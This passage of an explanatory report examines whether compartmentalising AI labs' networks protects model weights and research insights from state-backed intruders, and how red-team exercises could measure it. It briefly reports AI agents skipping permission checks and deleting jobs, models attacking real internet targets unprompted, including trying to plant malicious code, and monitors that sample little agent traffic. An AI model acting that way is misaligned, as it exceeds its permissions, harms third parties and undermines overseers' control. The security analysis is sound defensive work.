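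Even where the cost does grow, it stops only attackers with smaller budgets. In the example, a level 4 operation, with up to $10 million, could afford one compartment, while a level 5 operation, with up to $1 billion, could afford all ten several times over. Each further compartment also raises the risk of being caught, because the intruder has to approach more people and any of them might report it. In the crossing model, an intruder whom defenders evict after 120 days on average gets only about two of ten compartments. Against a top-priority operation, compartments therefore protect insights mainly by giving defenders more chances to catch the intruder before it has the full set.

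### What separation costs a lab

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions. They can't use their own devices or plug in outside drives, and they have to clear their desks. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works. Employees would have to report relationships, submit publications for review and, at level 5, work only on site, where some might also have to live.

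The ban on belonging to two top compartments especially hinders AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. Dr Chen knew what to ask for, but a researcher who has never heard of ALPINE's recipe cannot suggest that it would work better with SUMMIT's data, and the lab will never find out that it missed the idea.

Every request that gets through takes staff time. Ten compartments have 45 possible pairs. Suppose each pair needs one exchange a week, and preparing, approving and checking it takes three people two hours each. That is 270 hours a week, or about seven full-time jobs. If this slows research by 10%, the lab loses about five weeks of progress a year, whether or not anybody attacks it.

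Isolating weights also makes it harder to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data continually. Under the SL5 draft, weight enclaves could exchange that data only on disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might synchronise once a day this way, but admit that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. They are asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

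People under such pressure ask for exceptions. A few researchers with access to two compartments each can connect all of them, just as forgotten firewall rules can. For level 5, the study would allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. Anthropic's August report shows how an exception can outlive its purpose. According to the blog post, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made it start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only from the deletion, because its monitoring did not cover them. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

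The experts RAND consulted agreed that insights need compartments and that staff are the main risk. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against a state.

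They also disagreed about measures that would slow research and strain a lab's culture. Both sides largely accepted that strict security was needed and that it would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's insights were worth that much disruption. It might be worthwhile to protect an insight that could give a rival a year's progress, but probably not one that competitors will discover for themselves within weeks.

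## What observations would settle the question for AI labs?

The crossing model can use two speeds, the intruder's and the defenders', to estimate how well compartments would work. Most of the examples so far have had to assume these speeds. A lab deciding whether compartments are worth the disruption could measure both on its own network, along with three other quantities that affect how much an intruder would get.

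### Five quantities

The time to cross a boundary runs from the day testers control a machine on one side to the day they read a marked file on the other. Testers should log work and waiting separately, because AI agents shorten only the work. The lab also has to count unfinished crossings. Suppose five teams reach the same boundary. Three cross it, after 10, 20 and 60 days, and two are still stuck when the exercise ends, 180 days after they arrived. The three successful crossings took 30 days on average, but that figure leaves out the teams that the boundary delayed most. Together the five teams spent 450 days at the boundary and crossed it three times. If the chance of crossing is the same every day, the best estimate of the average crossing time is 450 divided by 3, or 150 days.

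A crossing should count as noticed only if a defender concludes, before the testers' next crossing, that an intruder is on the network. An alert that nobody reads should not count. If defenders notice 12 of 40 crossings, the estimated chance of noticing one is 30%, and an intruder would cross three boundaries unnoticed about 34% of the time. With only 40 crossings, the true chance of noticing one could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, which puts the chance of three unnoticed crossings between about 15% and 57%. The lab should also count false alarms, since defenders who treated every login as an attack would notice every crossing.

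The time to full eviction runs from the testers' entry until none of their access works. Testers list every password they steal and every program they hide. A month after the defenders declare the intruder gone, the testers try everything on the list. If anything works, the eviction was incomplete and the clock is still running. The clock starts at entry so that it includes the time before defenders respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's 90-minute response to contractors who misused its models came only after their way in had been open for several weeks and an outsider had tipped off the company.

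Without staging a break-in, a lab can count the boundaries that one captured account would open. It lists every account, key and certificate, including those that programs use, and tries each one at every boundary. The highest count matters more than the average, because an intruder needs only the account that opens the most. Machines belong on the list too. CISA's 2024 report covers an organisation where 42 machines, besides the domain controllers, stored a reusable login ticket for anyone who connected. Capturing one of them was enough to take over the domain.

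Before a lab can measure what share of its valuable material an intruder has collected by a given day, it has to decide what is valuable. Researchers could give each insight points for how much it would help a rival, and the lab could plant a decoy worth the same points next to it. If a team has 20% of the points on day 90 and 25% on day 180, segmentation looks to have contained it, whereas a rise from 20% to 80% would mean segmentation only slowed it down. For model weights, the lab would record how much of a single decoy file has left the network.

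### An exercise to measure them

A few executives, without telling the security staff, would agree on a period of six to twelve months in which testers may attack at any time. Three months would be too short, because half of the espionage intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for more than 122 days.

Several teams would start from different places, so that the inner boundaries are tested even if the outer one holds. One would begin outside the network with no access. Others would begin with an employee's laptop, a supplier's login or a researcher's account in one compartment. The last would control a program next to the decoy weights and would test only the defenses against copying the weights out, including any limit on outbound data.

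*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund such exercises at AI companies, and suggests reducing the attackers' advantages each round until the defenders can stop them. This would show how strong an attack the current defences can withstand. The proposal's precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 US government exercise that found defences inadequate even against fairly simple attacks. *AI Integrity* also notes that network testers seldom understand machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack a spy's skills, so each team would need both.

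The decoys have to look real. A file of random numbers, with the size and name of a weights file, can sit in the same enclave under the same protection. False training recipes are harder, because a researcher might find one and believe it. Somebody in each compartment therefore has to know which documents are fake. The security staff must not know, or they would watch the decoys more closely than the real files.

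Defenders would work as normal until the exercise ended, instead of being told to stand down as they were in CISA's 2024 test. A red team that lost its access would have to get back in on its own, and the time this took would also be a useful result.

None of this would separate the effect of segmentation from that of good monitoring or careful staff. To do that, the lab needs two copies of a smaller network, one segmented and one not, with the same machines, accounts and monitoring. It would assign teams to the copies at random and use each team only once, because attacking one copy would teach a team too much about the other. Suppose eight of ten teams take the decoys from the unsegmented copy and three of ten from the segmented one. If segmentation made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 3.5% of the time. With only five teams on each side,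 a gap at least as large as four against one would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

AI agents could attack the copies far more often. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 200 runs would cost about $34,000. But the copies have no real employees to deceive or wait for, so the lab would still need the live exercise.

### Cost and safety

Six teams of five people working for nine months would do about 22 person-years of work. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, they would cost about $11 million, which is slightly above the budget limit for a level 4 operation in RAND's scheme and about 1% of the limit for level 5. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) want a common specification to state the person-years and the budget, because companies often give testers too little time or forbid the tactics that matter. Three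 of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses that its advice could bring the company business.

Testers can also make a network less safe. CISA's 2024 team got in through a program that an earlier security test had probably left behind, so testers have to record and remove everything they install. Staff might also mistake a real spy for a tester during the exercise. Somebody outside the security team therefore needs the testers' logs to check within minutes whether suspicious activity came from the testers, but should tell the defenders only after they have responded.

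Testers who use AI agents have to contain them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a test from July 2026 in which AISI ran one challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without anyone telling it to. One model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

Findings are useful only if the lab fixes the flaws they reveal. Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, then retesting each repair. Repairs change the network during the exercise, so the lab has to record their dates and analyse crossings before and after them separately.

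### What hired testers cannot imitate

No commercial service can fully simulate a leading state's top-priority operation, according to Gekker and colleagues. A state can alter a chip before the lab buys it, but hired testers would need the maker's consent to do the same. The lab could plant a harmless program on a new server before delivery and see whether anyone finds it. This tests the lab's inspection of new equipment but doesn't show how easily a state could compromise the supplier.

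Testers cannot bribe or blackmail employees. If a volunteer plays the recruited spy, the exercise can measure how much such a person could take, but not how long a state would need to find and persuade one. Thiergart and colleagues describe the staff vetting in their draft standard as the closest that private companies can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough.

To simulate an attacker with stockpiled software flaws, the lab can give testers a free crossing, as if they had used a flaw nobody else knew about. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving testers this kind of access, along with insider logins, entry to the premises and full knowledge of the systems. The exercise then measures what defenders do after the crossing, but the lab still has to guess how many such flaws a state would use against it. In the crossing model with eviction at 30 days, one free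 crossing raises the chance of getting through three boundaries from 4% to 11%, and two raise it to 33%.

Gekker and colleagues think government testers could do better, because they can draw on intelligence about how states attack. They cite nuclear power, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at every operating US reactor. But a year-long exercise can't reproduce an intruder who keeps trying for five years.

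### How little a clean result proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

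Even if ten test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be one in four. For an 80% chance of keeping model weights from three states acting independently, each state's operation must fail about 93% of the time. To support that figure by testing alone, a lab would need to see 42 attacks fail in a row. At the assumed price, hiring even 30 separate teams would cost about $56 million, and there may not be that many good ones for hire.

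A lab learns much less from ten attempts by one team than from one attempt by each of ten teams, because a team brings the same tools, habits and gaps in its knowledge every time. If half of all capable teams know a trick that always opens the network and the other half never get in, a lab that hires one team for ten attempts has an even chance of seeing ten failures. With ten teams making one attempt each, the chance is about one in a thousand. In this example, the lab would learn no more from thirty attempts by three teams than from one attempt by each. Even separate teams' results are not fully independent, because the teams all face the same network and defenders. A result also becomes less reliable as staff open new connections.

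Clean results are much better evidence against a strong sceptical claim. If 60% of attacks succeeded, the chance of ten independent attempts all failing would be about 1 in 10,000. After ten such failures, a sceptic could no longer hold that attackers like these testers usually get through, but could still say that a state is a different kind of attacker.

The five measurements use the data better than a count of successes does. Ten failed attempts might still include 40 crossings and a dozen evictions, which is enough to estimate the speeds in the crossing model. But the answer then depends on the model's assumptions, above all that crossing one boundary doesn't make the next easier to cross.

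### Results that should change minds

Before the exercise starts, both sides could agree on what each result would mean. Otherwise, believers in segmentation can blame a bad result on the network's layout, and sceptics can dismiss a good one on the grounds that the testers were not spies.

| Result | "Segmentation limits the loss" | "It only delays the loss" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate teams take the decoy weights as quickly from the divided copy as from the undivided one | Believers should abandon the claim for this design | Much stronger |
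| Teams take the weights months later from the divided copy, and defenders notice none of them | Weaker, because nobody used the extra time | Stronger |
| Defenders evict most teams from the divided copy with under a fifth of the decoy insights, while teams take nearly all from the undivided one | Much stronger for insights, little change for weights | Sceptics should accept containment of insights against attackers of this class |
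| Testers get one free crossing at a boundary of their choice, and defenders still evict nearly all of them before the next | Much stronger | Sceptics should stop treating a single unknown flaw as decisive |
| One account opens most boundaries, and after repairs a new test finds no such account | Weaker at first, then restored | Weaker, because the lab could fix the fault |
| The lab makes the same repair, and each of the next three yearly tests finds another such account | Believers should doubt that a working lab can keep its compartments separate | Much stronger |
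| Defenders declare the testers gone, but half the teams still have access a month later | Weaker until eviction improves | Stronger |
| One team fails ten times | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

### What labs and reviewers publish now

No developer's public documents come close to settling the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

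AI labs' security promises rarely contain numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that plans "internal compartmentalization" and controls that will make theft "extremely difficult", at first for non-state attackers and eventually for states. That developer scored 0% in the review for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none.

Anthropic's August report includes a few figures relevant to detection. According to the blog post, the company's automated monitors check only 0.2% of the category of internal AI traffic in which the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating occurred. If the sampling is random, the monitors have about an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 requests an agent makes there. These monitors are meant to catch misbehaving AI agents, so the figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic would detect a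 human intruder.

An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The August report leaves out the specific weaknesses.

Outside reviewers can reach an unfavourable verdict using confidential material. Anthropic gave METR non-public documents for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A review of network security could work the same way, though METR's was about AI that automates research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is allowed to request an outside review of the August report but has not done so.

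Anthropic has also published a roadmap in which it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to protect its internal systems against theft of its weights by 1 July 2027. Meeting that target would not show how long an intruder would then need to steal them.

### Would the new state laws bring out the evidence?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds:

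1. access to a model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

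A legislative analysis from the California State Assembly gives the same condition of death or injury for reporting stolen weights. So does the engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and quietly studied them, nobody would be injured, so on a plain reading the developer would have nothing to report. The condition was deliberate in California, where an analysis from the Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

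The catastrophic-risk clause doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only harm that involves a model itself doing something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm must also include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

| Event at a lab | Reportable under New York's definition? |
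|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| Somebody uses stolen weights, and a person dies as a result | Yes |
| An intruder spends a year in the research network and copies every training recipe | No |
| Defenders evict an intruder one boundary away from the weights | No |
| An AI agent, acting without human oversight, steals weights worth over $1 billion | Arguable, since the developer still has the original |

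New York's original definition was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered the compromise or release of weights where this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a theft could have counted before anyone was hurt. A 2026 amendment replaced that definition before the law's start date of 1 January 2027.

The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Faster reporting helps officials respond, but the public will see little of what is reported. New York exempts the reports from its freedom-of-information law and will publish only anonymous totals, once a year from 2028. The Illinois bill has similar rules, with totals published from 2029.

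Audits are more promising. New York dropped them from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Skadden describes Illinois as the first state to require them. The Illinois bill requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. From 2028, an independent auditor with access to the unredacted documents checks every year whether the developer has complied. The developer then publishes a summary and the auditor's report, but may remove anything that would endanger its trade secrets or cybersecurity.

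Such an audit checks whether a developer has kept its promises, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. But if a developer's framework included a promise to run a yearly unannounced exercise, the auditor would have to check that it took place. Nobody yet knows whether good audit results mean fewer break-ins, and Gekker and colleagues call for research on this. The Illinois bill's security item mentions only weights, so an audit might leave out algorithmic insights, the secrets that compartments are best suited to protect.

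### What a lab could publish safely

A lab could publish the results of an exercise without describing its network. For example, it might report that six teams spent 22 person-years attacking the network, that defenders noticed 30% of crossings, and that full eviction took 40 days on average. It might also report that the best captured account opened six boundaries before repairs and two after them, and that no team had more than a fifth of the decoy insights by day 180. The lab would also have to state where the teams started and what access it gave them, because the same figures mean much less if every team started outside the network with no access.

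The lab would keep secret the layout, the products, the routes the testers took and the alarms that detected them. It could report crossing times in broad bands, such as under a week or over six months. It could also wait to publish until it had made its repairs and tested them again.

Publishing a lab's figures would still carry some risk, because an intruder who knows that eviction takes 40 days on average can plan a theft that takes 10. Several labs could reduce this risk by giving their figures to an independent body that publishes only the combined results. Combined results can hide one very weak lab, so a regulator would need to see each lab's figures in confidence.

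Labs would also be tempted to publish only their good results. To prevent this, a lab could file the plan for each exercise with an auditor before starting it, and the auditor could publish the number of exercises started each year. Readers would then know how many results were missing, whereas nobody knows how many real intrusions never become public.
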